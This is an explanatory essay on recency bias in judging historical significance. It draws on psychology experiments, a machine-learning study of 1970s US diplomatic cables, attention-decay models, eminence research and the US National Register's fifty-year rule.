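Researchers asked 95 students how far away a day one month off felt, on a scale from 1 to 10. The day felt closer when it was a month ahead (an average of 5.22) than when it was a month ago (6.52). Commuters at a Boston train station gave similar answers about a day one year off. In the best of the simple comparisons, 323 people rated how far away Valentine's Day felt, either eight days before it or seven days after. It felt closer beforehand (3.93 against 4.76 on a seven-point scale), even though it was a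 day further off.

Caruso and colleagues then used virtual-reality headsets to move 80 students along a road. Three weeks ahead felt closer than three weeks ago to students moving forwards, but the difference disappeared among those moving backwards.

Aksentijevic and Treider noticed that, oddly, the average rating for a year ago was 6.34, slightly lower than for a month ago. Each person had rated only one interval and apparently stretched the scale to fit it, so the ratings are a poor measure of absolute distance. If people imagine the end of the scale at different places for the past and the future, that alone could produce the asymmetry.

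Their own experiment had 60 students, of whom 40 walked up and down a corridor, watched someone else do so, or imagined one or the other, while 20 did none of this. Moving towards a target did not make the future feel closer than it felt to the students who had stayed still. Moving backwards made the future feel further away and the past closer. But they asked about three weeks ahead and one year ago, on different scales, so they did not compare equally distant past and future events. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against forward movement as the explanation for the asymmetry than against the asymmetry itself. The asymmetry also has some support from experiments with children, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, in which 4- and 5-year-olds felt that a coming event was closer than an equally distant past one.

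Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson claimed in *A Wrinkle in Time* (2008) that people also give more weight to future events than to past ones, and this claim is more important for judgements of significance. People in their studies asked for more compensation for something they were going to do than for the same thing already done, and offered others more too. The difference appeared when different people judged the two cases but disappeared when the same person judged both, which suggests that people regard it as a mistake once they see it. Caruso later reported that people also judge a wrong more harshly before it happens than afterwards.

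*Unsuccessful replications and extensions of Temporal Value Asymmetry* (El Habibi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) closely repeated three of the experiments and found no support for the asymmetry in either money or moral judgement. The evidence that people *feel* more strongly about future events than past ones is better but mixed. *Looking forward, looking back*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's record of replications, reports that a 2025 attempt succeeded for menstruation but only partly for Thanksgiving and vacations.

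### Fear, surprise and having been there

Some events still seem large long after they happened. *Collective events and individual affect shape autobiographical memory* (Rouhani, Stanley and Adolphs, 2023) used a project that had followed more than 1,000 American adults through 2020, repeatedly recording their moods. In December 2020, and again one and two years later, participants wrote down events they remembered from that year and then dated them.

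March 2020, when the pandemic emergency and the lockdowns began, stood out every time people were asked. The researchers estimated that people recalled about three times as many events from that month as from other months when asked in December 2020, and almost five times as many two years later. March 2021 had no such peak.

The same data also show an ordinary but much smaller recency effect. In early December, people recalled about 70% more from November than from October. The 2020 election could explain that year's gap, but November also stood out in 2021, when there was no presidential election. The shock of March outweighed nine months of distance, and memories of it grew relative to other months as time passed.

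Negative feelings were part of the reason. The more anxious, stressed or depressed participants had been during a month, the more likely they were to recall something from it later. Positive feelings had no such effect. But people with lasting depression or post-traumatic stress recalled less overall.

The peak is not evidence of bias, because March 2020 was the most consequential month of that year for many people. Surprise, fear and real change would all produce the same peak. Rouhani and colleagues also asked people what they remembered, not what mattered.

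In 2022 the researchers showed a new group of people the main news stories from each month of 2020. The group rated how memorable and emotional the stories were, and how far apart in time pairs of them felt. Lockdown made the time between stories on either side of it feel shorter. The researchers had thought this might happen because months spent at home had little to tell them apart, but they had also thought the start of the pandemic might act as a boundary and make the time feel longer. The result agrees with many theories that Stojić and Nadasdy summarise, in which a period seems longer in retrospect the more changes people remember from it. So felt distance also depends on what happened in between, which the logarithmic rule leaves out.

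Having lived through an event also matters. Wentura and Schuck (2025), in *The connotation of "old"*, tested when people start to feel that something belongs to their own time. They recruited film fans born between the 1960s and the 1990s and analysed results from 189 of them. In each trial, participants saw the poster of an Oscar-nominated film, which they were told to ignore. A fifth of a second later, they saw another poster from either the 1960s or the 2010s and had to sort it as "old" or "new" as fast as they could. If the first poster seemed new to them, it should speed up the answer "new" and slow down "old".

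Wentura and Schuck found that films released after a participant's mid-teens tended to function as "new", however old they were. The effect was small, averaging 21 milliseconds, and was largest when the researchers set the cutoff at age 16. By that cutoff, "new" films went back to about 1976 for a 61-year-old tested in December 2021, but only to about 2012 for a 25-year-old. The effect did not depend on whether participants knew the films.

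Wentura and Schuck call this an *expanded present*. It implies a step at adolescence and something like a plateau afterwards, which conflicts with a smooth curve of felt distance. But the evidence for the step is thin. Everyone finds the films of the 1960s old and those of the 2010s new, so treating all participants as if they were 61 already produced an effect of almost 15 milliseconds. Each person's own age accounted only for the rest of the effect, though it did better than nearly all random assignments of ages. The youngest group didn't fit the pattern well, since they also responded to films from their childhood as new, perhaps because streaming has weakened the link between a film and its year.

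Wentura and Schuck also discuss a study in which people chose the five best football players of all time. They favoured players who were in mid-career when they themselves were adolescents. Ease of recall can't be the whole explanation, because people chose from a list. Choosing the best players is also closer to judging importance than anything in the film experiment, but the result supports the youth effect rather than recency bias.

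### Which of these concern importance?

Availability, surprise and negative emotion influence which events people remember, and therefore which ones they name in an open-ended list. This makes them good candidates for explaining recency skew, but none of the experiments on them asked people to judge significance. Logarithmic compression, the sense that the future is closer than the past, and the expanded present all concern how distant events feel, but a person can feel that 2001 was not long ago without thinking that it mattered more than 1914.

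Only construal level theory and the claim that future events weigh more make direct predictions about value. Both have replicated poorly, and even if construal level theory held, it would predict that some old events seem larger. Researchers still need an experiment that changes how distant an event feels without changing what people know about it, then measures how much they think it mattered.

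## Can people tell at the time which events will matter?

People would have difficulty ranking recent events even if nothing distorted their memory or sense of distance, because many of the consequences have not happened yet. Arthur Danto's Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that has happened so far, would have the same difficulty. When Isaac Newton was born, the Chronicler could record only that a baby had been born, because Newton's discoveries were still in the future.

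Danto called a description of an event that refers to later events, such as "a famous scientist was born", a *narrative sentence*. Historians often use such sentences to explain why an event mattered. An event's significance depends on what comes after it, which an observer at the time cannot know. As *What did Danto show?* points out, more information about the present would not help. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, use the storming of the Bastille to show how much the Chronicler would have to foresee. Predicting the French Revolution would not have been enough, because the Revolution also changed what people meant by sovereignty.

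Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. A man becomes a grandfather when his daughter gives birth in another country, though he himself has not changed. In the same way, the Chronicler's entry for 1618 may leave out nothing about the incident in Prague itself. But significance is a relation to later events, so the objection doesn't help anyone who has to rank events.

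Danto's argument is a good reason for rules that impose a waiting period, but it rules out only certainty, and a good guess may be enough to call an event historic. Risi and colleagues mention the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, which people called historic at the time and still do. Such examples prove little, because anyone can pick them in hindsight. A fair test must also count events that people called historic and then forgot, and important events that nobody noticed at the time.

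### Two million cables

Ideally, experts would rate every event as it happened, and another team would rate the same events decades later by the same rules. As a substitute, Risi and colleagues used 1,952,029 US State Department cables, which are messages between Washington and its embassies. The cables date from 1973, when the department began to store them electronically, to 1979, the last year then open to researchers. Most are routine, such as travel schedules and notes on embassy parties.

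The diplomats did not rate the importance of their cables, so the researchers built a score from how the diplomats had labelled each one. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables, picked out 22 pieces of handling information that seemed to indicate importance or unimportance, and gave each a positive or negative weight. A cable's score is the sum of its weights. The label "Cherokee", which meant that the president or secretary of state should see the cable, raised the score, as did a "secret" classification. Labels for administrative business lowered it.

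The later judgement came from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record, which professional historians compile decades after the events. By law it must be thorough, accurate and reliable. Its editors chose 1,723 of the cables, or about one in 1,130.

The diplomats' labels did help predict which cables the editors would choose. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) described the overall link as weak, because the top-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to enter the record. But the editors chose fewer than one cable in a thousand, so a top-scoring cable was more than forty times as likely to be chosen as an average one, though still very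 unlikely.

### Precision, recall and F1

To turn scores into predictions, the researchers set a threshold and treated every cable above it as a prediction that historians would choose it. A hit is a predicted cable that the editors did choose, a false alarm is one that they did not, and a miss is a chosen cable below the threshold. Then

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

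Precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of chosen cables that the predictions caught. A high threshold tends to give good precision and poor recall, and a low one the reverse. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for perfect prediction and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does. Risi and colleagues reported the highest F1 score possible at any threshold, which makes the predictions look slightly better than they were.

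They began with an easy version of the task, mixing the 1,723 chosen cables with an equal number of others drawn at random, and then added more and more of the remaining cables. The right-hand column below shows the score for predicting that historians would choose every cable.

| Other cables per chosen cable | F1 of the diplomats' score | F1 of choosing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
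| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (all cables) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The drop from 0.86 to 0.05 does not mean that the diplomats' labels became less informative, since each cable has the same score in every row. Suppose a rule picks out 10% of the chosen cables and only 0.23% of the others, which is roughly what the diplomats' score managed on the cables of 1979. If there are *r* other cables for each chosen one, then

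precision = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.0023 × *r*)

Precision is 98% when *r*, the number of unimportant events for each important one, is 1. It falls to 30% when *r* is 100, and to 2% when *r* is 1,900, which is about the true figure for 1979. Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when nearly all events are unimportant. This is the strongest part of the study, and it applies well beyond diplomacy, because most of what happens on any day will not matter in fifty years.

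### A better-informed chronicler

Danto's argument concerns any observer, so Risi and colleagues also built a stand-in for the Chronicler. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into groups, on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested it on those from 1979. The classifier used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small sets of yes-or-no questions, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before. Its thousands of features included the cables' subject labels and their text, which another program had reduced to a mixture of 500 topics.

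Historians had chosen 168 of the roughly 322,000 cables from 1979:

| 1979 cables | Diplomats' score | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 770 | 200 |
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.036 | 0.147 |

Both methods did far better than chance, as 770 cables drawn at random would on average contain less than half a hit. The classifier's F1 was four times as high, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. (Scientific American compared 0.14 with 0.05, but the 0.05 comes from all seven years.) Both methods missed more than four-fifths of the chosen cables, and their hits were mostly different, with only three in common.

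Unlike an observer in 1979, the classifier had some hindsight about what historians find interesting, because it learned from the editors' choices among the cables of 1973 to 1978, which nobody could have known until decades later. But its analysis of the text was crude. Among the cables the editors chose, the one with the second-lowest score belonged to a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The word "homosexuality" was not prominent in any of the 500 topics, and the cable was unclassified and labelled as administrative. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

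That miss matters for the "artificial archivist" that Risi and colleagues propose, which would narrow down what historians have to read. Scientific American reports that a version tuned for recall discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those that historians had chosen. At those rates, someone working on 1979 would read about 13,000 cables to find some 134 of the 168. That would save a lot of reading, but using the tool to decide what to preserve would be riskier, because a destroyed record can't be recovered. *AI in Archival Science* (2024), a review, cites research that found AI is already automating appraisal, the choice of which records an archive acquires.

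### Were the diplomats predicting anything?

A diplomat marks a cable "flash" to have it read at once, not to predict whether historians will care about it. A passing crisis may need that label, while a slow change in the oil market may not. The 25 highest-scoring false alarms were almost all secret, and many had high urgency or "Cherokee" labels. The top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders, which were sensible to keep quiet whether or not they would ever matter to historians.

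The count of 770 "historic" cables comes from the threshold that gave the best F1, not from diplomats' own labels. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses. Risi and colleagues conclude that contemporaries tended to exaggerate importance, but the same pattern would appear if careful people had only weak clues for finding very rare items. The two historians who chose the score's weights also knew how the 1970s had turned out, although the researchers admit that the score is an imperfect substitute for what contemporaries thought.

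The official record has problems too. Its editors could not have read two million cables, and they may have used the same labels to decide where to look. If so, the diplomats' score is too high, because it partly reflects how the editors searched. The editors could also document an event with a telephone transcript or a planning memorandum, in which case an important cable on the same event would count as a false alarm. Emily Erikson, a sociologist at Yale who was not involved, told Scientific American that inclusion depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians. Risi and colleagues also ask how much scholars agree about which records are historic. Without a measure of that agreement, it's hard to say how far an F1 of 0.147 falls below what one historian could achieve in predicting another's choices.

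The most serious objection is that many cables can concern the same event. The negotiations between Egypt and Israel produced many cables, and editors needed only a few to represent them. When the researchers read the classifier's 173 false alarms, they found that 83 concerned the same subjects as its hits. If all of these count as correct, precision rises from 13.5% to 55% and F1 to about 0.24. An automatic check that accepted cables with similar text hardly changed precision, so the true figure is uncertain. The researchers do not report reading the diplomats' 753 false alarms in the same way, and doing so might raise the diplomats' precision too. The objection explains the misses less well.

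Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia and one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in such errors. The study can't show that this is recency bias, because diplomats labelled each cable when it was new and never compared a new event with an old one. It does show that the diplomats singled out many matters that historians passed over, and missed nine in ten of the cables that historians chose.

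### Counting cables instead of reading labels

Connelly's group at Columbia had earlier tried to find important events from the volume of cables alone. Gao, Goetz and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents*, looked at the share of each day's cables that carried a given subject label, such as South Vietnam or human rights. Their method fits a line of flat steps to that share over time and looks for "bursts", periods when the line stays above the label's usual level. It ranks bursts by how improbable their traffic would be at the usual level, so taller and longer bursts rank higher.

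The two largest bursts in the diplomatic cables of 1973 to 1977 were filing artefacts. One came from a transport label that diplomats had overused and then largely dropped, and the other apparently from archivists' decision to stop keeping visa records. The next ten, which included the Yom Kippur War and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel, matched events in all four reference works that Gao and colleagues consulted. Among the smaller bursts, the share that matched recognised events seemed to fall, but the researchers did not evaluate these hundreds of bursts systematically. The results are evidence that some major events set off a surge of cables at the time, but they give little indication of how many important events the method misses because they drew little attention.

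The Declassification Engine's *Machine Made History* describes a small comparison in which Daniel Sargent, a historian at Berkeley, ranked 49 events from the same five years by their effect on later developments, before he saw the computer's list. The fall of Saigon ranked fourth by volume of cables, but Sargent put it 31st because it ended a conflict whose outcome was already settled. He put the arrest of China's Gang of Four, the radical allies of Mao Zedong, seventh. It "barely registered with Americans at the time", he wrote, but the struggle over China's future after Mao had vast consequences. The ranking is one historian's judgment, and Sargent called his preference for new economic and human rights concerns an interpretative bias.

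The computer's list also favoured recent events, though human judgement had not caused this. After the researchers removed the two filing artefacts, six of the top ten bursts came from 1977, the last of the five years, compared with three of Sargent's top ten. The researchers attributed this partly to the model treating the end of the data as the end of a burst. It is worth checking for this effect before attributing a cluster of recent events in an automated ranking to bias.

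There are similar hints in other archives. *Event Flow* (2021), a study of Dutch newspaper front pages from 1950 to 1995, found that some events changed the news but are not remembered as having had an impact, while others are remembered that way but did not change the news. *Spatiotemporal Clustering with Neyman-Scott Processes via Connections to Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2022) used a new model to separate overlapping events in 34,732 cables from the summer of 1976. The model distinguished the American Bicentennial from the Israeli hostage rescue at Entebbe, which both took place on July 4, while a simpler model with one cluster per week merged them. Neither study tested whether people at the time could predict historians' judgements.

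### Could a language model repeat the test?

A current language model would capture the cables' meaning far better than a mixture of 500 topics does, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 test with one. Its training text includes decades of writing about the 1970s, so if it picked out the cable on gay hiring, it might be drawing on later histories, a problem researchers call lookahead bias.

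One remedy is to train a model only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. To check whether later knowledge had leaked in, they took descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how improbable each was under the model. Descriptions of events after 1913 were more improbable, while a modern model's ratings stayed fairly flat across the centuries. Leaks are hard to prevent, however. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a larger model trained on text from before 1931, and Luo and colleagues report that it correctly named the US president of 1936.

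An improbable event is not necessarily significant, so these measurements do not show whether such a model could identify which events of 1913 would matter. A direct test would be to give the model reports from that year, ask it to rank them by significance, and compare its ranking with later histories. The ranking might still not match what people thought in 1913. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to answer as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s, warns that models trained on texts from the past might still struggle to answer from a specific point of view.

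Historians could also test how well they judge the significance of current events. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, propose tournaments in which historians predict what unseen documents will show and organisers score the answers. A tournament on significance would need participants to rank this year's events now and state their confidence, and a later panel to rank the same events without seeing the first list.

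## How does a canon settle, and does waiting correct the judgement?

If people judge their own time badly, the obvious remedy is to wait. David Hume gave the classic argument for this in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He wrote that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable, but never for long or everywhere, whereas people in Paris and London still admired Homer, who had pleased readers in Athens and Rome. In the preface to his 1765 edition of Shakespeare, Samuel Johnson called a century the usual test of literary merit and observed that Shakespeare had outlived it. By then the topical allusions had lost their point and Shakespeare's friends and enemies were dead, so Johnson thought that people could only be reading the plays for pleasure.

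Johnson also noticed that waiting introduces its own error, since critics judge living authors by their worst work and dead ones by their best. A century isn't always enough. Hume thought that ranking John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. Bunyan had then been dead for 69 years, and *The Pilgrim's Progress* now has far more readers than Addison's essays. In 1779 Johnson himself ridiculed the strained comparisons of John Donne, who had been dead for 148 years. Donne's standing recovered in the early twentieth century, helped by T. S. Eliot's praise, and English courses now regularly include him. Either Johnson's age was wrong about Donne or ours is, and we can't tell which from the test of time.

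### What would waiting help a historian to see?

Hume and Johnson wanted to know which books were good, while history teachers have to decide which events to teach, and some have written down their criteria. In 1980 Geoffrey Partington listed five: how important an event was to people living at the time, how deeply it affected them, how many it affected, for how long, and how far it helps us understand the present. Christine Counsell's 2004 list has five Rs: remarkable, remembered, resonant, revealing, and resulting in change. Peter Seixas, who worked on history education in Canada, had two main criteria, that an event brought deep and lasting change to many people or that it helps people understand issues they care about. He counted an event as significant if it met either one.

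Waiting helps with some criteria of significance much more than with others. Contemporaries know better than anyone later how much an event matters to them, and they can often make a fair guess at how many people it affects. They cannot know how long its effects will last, and the only remedy is to wait. Waiting cannot settle an event's relevance or resonance, because both change as the present changes. "Remembered" is circular as a test of significance, since teachers who choose an event because people remember it will cause more people to remember it.

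### Talk fades, records last

Researchers can now measure how attention falls as works and people age. Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed the best-known model in 2019. They split attention into *communicative memory*, which people keep alive by talking, and *cultural memory*, which survives in books, recordings and other records. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020), a follow-up, defines the four quantities in the model:

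- *N* is the total attention at the start, all of it talk.
- *p* is the rate at which people forget what they only talk about.
- *r* is the rate at which talk passes into records.
- *q* is the rate at which attention to the records fades.

Each year, then, talk loses a share *p* + *r*, while the records gain *r* times the remaining talk and lose a share *q* of what they hold. Adding the two together gives the attention *A* after *t* years:

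*A*(*t*) = *N* / (*p* + *r* − *q*) × [(*p* − *q*) × e^(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r* × e^(−*qt*)]

The first exponential decays quickly and the second slowly. In an invented example, two groups of films both have *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.01. The blockbusters start with 100 units of attention but leave few records (*r* = 0.02). The quieter films start with 50 units and prompt more writing (*r* = 0.10).

| Years after release | Blockbusters | Quieter films |
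|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 31 | 20 |
| 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 8.9 |

The quieter films overtake the blockbusters in the tenth year. By the fiftieth they get almost twice as much attention, and the ratio then stays the same because attention to both groups falls by 1% a year. A canon could settle in this way. It settles on whatever people wrote down and kept consulting, which may or may not be what was best or most consequential.

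In this model, waiting only partly corrects a recency bias. It removes the advantage that new things get from talk, but not the advantage they get from the slow phase, which is a constant percentage decline each year. With *q* at 1%, a work that is 58 years younger than an otherwise identical one keeps an advantage of about 1.8 to 1.

Candia and colleagues fitted the formula to citations of physics papers and patents, and to online attention to songs, films and athletes' biographies. It fitted better than earlier researchers' single-phase curves. Talk dominated for about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. But the researchers followed only the papers and patents over time. For the rest, they compared the attention older and newer items received at about the same moment, so low attention to songs of the 1960s could reflect the songs' age or something about the 1960s. The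 curves also describe averages for items with similar achievements, so they don't show which film will last.

Other studies put the change of phase much earlier. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) used daily Wikipedia views of articles on earthquakes, attacks, air accidents and the deaths of notable people, and placed the change 10 to 11 days after the peak. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) covered 2,362 people and found that the burst of mentions after a death fell below the lasting level after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter. Two weeks and twenty years can't both be the length of communicative memory. More likely, attention falls steeply at first on any timescale, and where researchers find the bend depends on how fine or long their data are. These curves may therefore be an unreliable guide to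 how long to wait.

### Number-one songs and famous artists

Spivack, Philibotte and colleagues (2019), in *Who remembers the Beatles?*, tested how well young people recognise music from before their time. They randomly chose two American number-one singles from each year from 1940 to 2015, 152 in all. Each of more than 600 participants, whose average age was 21, heard seven of the songs and said whether they recognised each one.

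On average, they recognised 72% of the songs from 2001 to 2015, 37% of those from 1960 to 2000, and 19% of those from the 1940s and 1950s. Going back in time, recognition dropped steeply until the turn of the millennium, stayed level for about four decades, and then dropped again. The formula above doesn't allow for the second drop, but nearly all the participants were young, so the study can't separate the effect of a song's age from the effect of what their parents played at home.

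The spread within each period is more informative than the averages. Recent songs were all recognised about equally often, with a typical song only 8 percentage points from the average for its time, compared with 18 points for songs from 1960 to 2000. Participants knew Percy Sledge's "When a Man Loves a Woman" (1966) extremely well, but hardly anyone knew Dawn's "Knock Three Times" (1971). Some hits had evidently been remembered and others forgotten, but the time a song spent at number one had no correlation with how many people recognised it later. All 152 songs were huge hits, though, so the result doesn't show whether chart success separates hits from failures.

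How often people play a song on Spotify predicted recognition well (a rank correlation of 0.73). This doesn't prove that the best songs survive, because people play songs they already know, and hearing songs played is how they come to know them. Spivack and colleagues suspect that the music of the 1960s to 1990s was special, but say that testing this will take another study in about 30 years.

Reputations can also fall for reasons other than reassessment. In *The fragility of artists' reputations from 1795 to 2020*, Zhang, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) traced more than 3,300 famous painters, architects, composers, musicians and writers through two centuries of text. They used word embeddings, which represent a word by the words that tend to appear around it, with a separate set for every five years. Most artists' reputations peaked just before death and then fell by nearly one standard deviation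 per century. If the other artists' reputations did not change, a fall of that size would take an artist who ranked above 84% of them to the middle of the field by the end of Johnson's century.

The fall was steepest for artists who had been most popular while alive. Contemporaries may have overrated their favourites, but chance would produce some of the same pattern, because artists with extreme scores will probably get less extreme ones when measured again. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the decline to changes in taste and to artists' reduced visibility. If people stop praising a composer because they no longer hear the music, the later judgement rests on less information and doesn't correct the earlier one.

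### Subtracting the present

Psychologists have measured eminence since the 1860s, when Francis Galton began using reputation as a gauge of ability. They usually count how many pages or mentions a person gets in reference books. These books may give too much space to the recent past, an error some researchers call *epochcentrism*, so the counts need correcting, and there are several ways to do it.

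The simplest correction for recency bias is a cut-off date. In *Measuring Achievement*, Murray (2003) compiled inventories of notable people in the arts, sciences and philosophy between 800 BC and 1950. He counted 4,002 of them as significant because they appeared in at least half of the sources for their field. Half of these came after 1800, in the last 150 of some 2,750 years. Murray thought that stopping at 1950 removed most of the epochcentrism (bias towards one's own era). He thought the rest lay mainly in the early twentieth century, so readers could imagine his graph stopping at 1900 instead.

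Waiting works if the bias is confined to the fast phase, when people are still talking, but it doesn't remove a slow decay. If the space reference books give a person shrank by only a tenth of a percent a year, someone from 1900 would still get 2.7 times as much as an equally accomplished person from 900. Murray's main argument was that Europe and North America dominated the inventories, and a bias that affects all regions alike would leave their shares intact. But the trend across centuries remains doubtful. *Accomplishment––or Fame*, a review in First Things, raised the broader objection that counting entries in reference books measures who has prestige now, not who accomplished most.

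The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton preferred to estimate the trend and remove it statistically. *Abstracts 1-199* summarises his 1976 study of 2,012 Western thinkers from 580 BC to 1900, in which more recent thinkers tended to be more eminent. Including each thinker's date in the equation, along with traits such as the breadth of their beliefs, lets a researcher compare people as if they had all lived at the same time. In a 1975 study of creativity in Europe, he allowed for curved trends as well as straight ones.

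Later centuries had more people and more schools, and may have produced more important thinkers. A regression on date treats the whole trend as an artefact, so it subtracts any real growth along with the bias. A skewed list can't show a bias by itself, because the skew may also reflect real growth.

Simonton (1998), in *Achieved Eminence in Minority and Majority Cultures*, notes that some studies find a bias towards modern figures, some find a "classicist bias" towards older ones, and others find no trend. Excluding or discounting recent figures would make a classicist bias worse. Simonton also argues that a person's standing probably doesn't stabilise until after death, when the list of achievements is complete. He took all the main sources for his own study from 1991 to 1996 to avoid epochcentric biases. This prevents comparisons between a 1920s encyclopedia and a 1990s one, but it can't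 remove a preference that all writers from 1991 to 1996 shared.

### Fifty years and a building

The US National Register of Historic Places, the federal list of buildings and sites worth preserving, normally excludes properties whose significance dates from the past fifty years. Stiles (2010), in *50 Years Reconsidered*, traces the idea to the Historic Sites Survey of the 1930s, which looked for places that might join the National Park System. In 1937 the survey's advisory board restricted the survey to sites from before 1870 to avoid controversy about recent matters. In 1952 the board replaced the fixed date with a fifty-year window that moves forward each year. There is no record of why it chose fifty years. The National Park Service wrote the limit into the criteria for the National Register soon after Congress created the register in 1966.

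The Park Service's guidance gives a more historical reason for waiting than avoiding quarrels. Sherfy and Luce (1979), in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Nominating Properties that Have Achieved Significance*, revised until 1998, want to keep out places of merely "contemporary, faddish value". They say time brings education, the judgement of earlier decades and "the dispassion of distance". They admit that the fifty-year threshold is arbitrary and warn against applying it year by year. Historians come to understand whole periods together, such as the First World War or the Depression, so a building aged 51 should not be favoured over a similar one aged 49.

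The waiting period also starts from the event that made a place significant, not from when it was built. Flannery O'Connor's farmhouse in Georgia is much older than her writing, but its significance dates from 1951, when she moved in.

Properties less than fifty years old can qualify for the National Register of Historic Places if they have "exceptional importance", which Sherfy and Luce deliberately leave undefined and which need not be national. Dulles Airport's terminal, built in 1962, became eligible in 1978, two years after architects had voted it the third most significant building in the nation's first 200 years. Graceland was listed in 1991 for its association with Elvis Presley. By the end of 1994, 2,035 of about 64,000 listings, roughly 3%, had been made under the exception, and about a third of these were important mainly to their own communities. Nearly all of them are now more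 than fifty years old, so a panel could rate them again to see how well the early judgements have held up.

Critics complain that owners demolish buildings before they are old enough to qualify. Architectural historians made the same objection to the 1870 limit. Stiles argues that the age requirement also encourages people to equate old with good. Stiles adds that the exception for newer buildings admits icons but neglects ordinary motels and shops, even though preservationists value such buildings from earlier periods.

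*Listed, obliterated or status unknown*, a study of the rule from 1966 to 2010, tested the complaint by tracing 145 buildings from the 1960s that had won awards from the American Institute of Architects. More than 75% were still standing in good condition, so fewer had been lost than critics had estimated. The average loss was at most about 0.6% a year over roughly 45 years. Only 6% were on the register, although nearly all could probably have qualified as exceptional. But owners have more reason to keep award-winning buildings than ordinary ones, so losses among ordinary buildings may be much higher.

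Cities with a shorter age limit, or none, offer a rough test of the rule. When Stiles surveyed them, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco had no age limit for local landmarks, New York's was 30 years and Seattle's was 25. Recent properties still made up only 2 to 4% of designations in the places she surveyed, about the same share as on the national register. Dropping the rule evidently doesn't lead to many fashionable listings. It may not save many buildings either, perhaps because people now think historic means fifty years old. In Aspen, Colorado, officials who tried to protect modernist houses and chalets met public opposition and had to rewrite their criteria several times.

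Some officials treat the limit as more rigid than it is. Carroll Van West, the Tennessee state historian, argues in NCPH's *The fifty-year stumbling block* that it is only a guideline, and that good research can get a recent site listed. He used the exception for civil rights sites in Birmingham, Alabama, because a large scholarly literature already existed. Others use the rule, which officials designed to prevent hasty judgement, as a substitute for judgement. *Interpreting the 50-Year Rule* (2017) reports that some archaeologists think they must record and evaluate anything more than fifty years old, at great public expense.

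The rule is a crude but sensible correction for recency bias when a wrong listing does a lot of harm and a late one does little. The opposite is often true of buildings, because an agency can remove a bad listing but can't rebuild a house that was demolished before it was listed.

### Who does the remembering?

Waiting helps only if later judges are better placed than earlier ones and reasonably independent of them. In *Cultural Capital* (1993), the literary scholar John Guillory gives reasons to doubt that they are independent. He argues that works become canonical through schools, which decide what pupils read and who learns to read and write well enough to take part. Which works survive therefore depends on syllabuses and access to education as well as merit.

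This undermines Hume's best evidence. Many readers of Homer in Paris and London had learned Greek and Latin from a curriculum that descended from Roman schooling, so they didn't come to agree with the Romans independently. Two thousand years of agreement may include far fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

Guillory thinks that women and minorities were kept out of the canon less by critics than by societies that denied them the education writers needed. Neither waiting nor a fair panel of later judges can restore books that nobody had the chance to write.

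In a 1998 study, Simonton took 294 African Americans who had entries in three standard Black reference works and looked for them in comparable general American ones. He found no mention of 49, one in six. For the remaining 245, the rankings of eminence in the two sets of works mostly matched, though they could differ for athletes, jazz and blues musicians and civil rights activists. So who compiled the record seems to have affected who was included more than how those included were ranked. The similarity of the rankings doesn't prove that they reflect merit, because Black and White scholars may have drawn on the same newspapers, prizes and earlier histories.

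A cut-off date does not prevent presentism, the habit of judging the past by present concerns, which can raise the standing of a very old event as easily as a recent one. The historian Lynn Hunt's 2002 essay *Against Presentism* used the word both for this habit and for historians' drift towards recent periods, and only the drift resembles recency bias.

Rating a past event higher because of present concerns isn't always a mistake. In 1856 the American scientist Eunice Foote showed that sunlight warmed a cylinder of carbon dioxide more than one of ordinary air, and she suggested that an atmosphere with more of the gas would be hotter. Scientists largely forgot the paper until about 2010, and she now appears in many histories of climate science. Her reputation has risen because people care about the climate, but her paper has had little effect on what came after it. The coal-fired steam engine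 is also rated higher now, for a better reason. Its emissions are still warming the planet, so a historian today can count consequences that had not yet happened in 1926.

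## When do recent events deserve more weight?

Anyone who says that people overrate the recent past must have some idea of how much weight it deserves. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 72% of the events and 78% of the people that students named were from the twentieth or twenty-first century. Those shares seem enormous because the last 100 years make up only 10% of the last 1,000, but that comparison gives equal weight to a year when 300 million people were alive and a year when 6 billion were.

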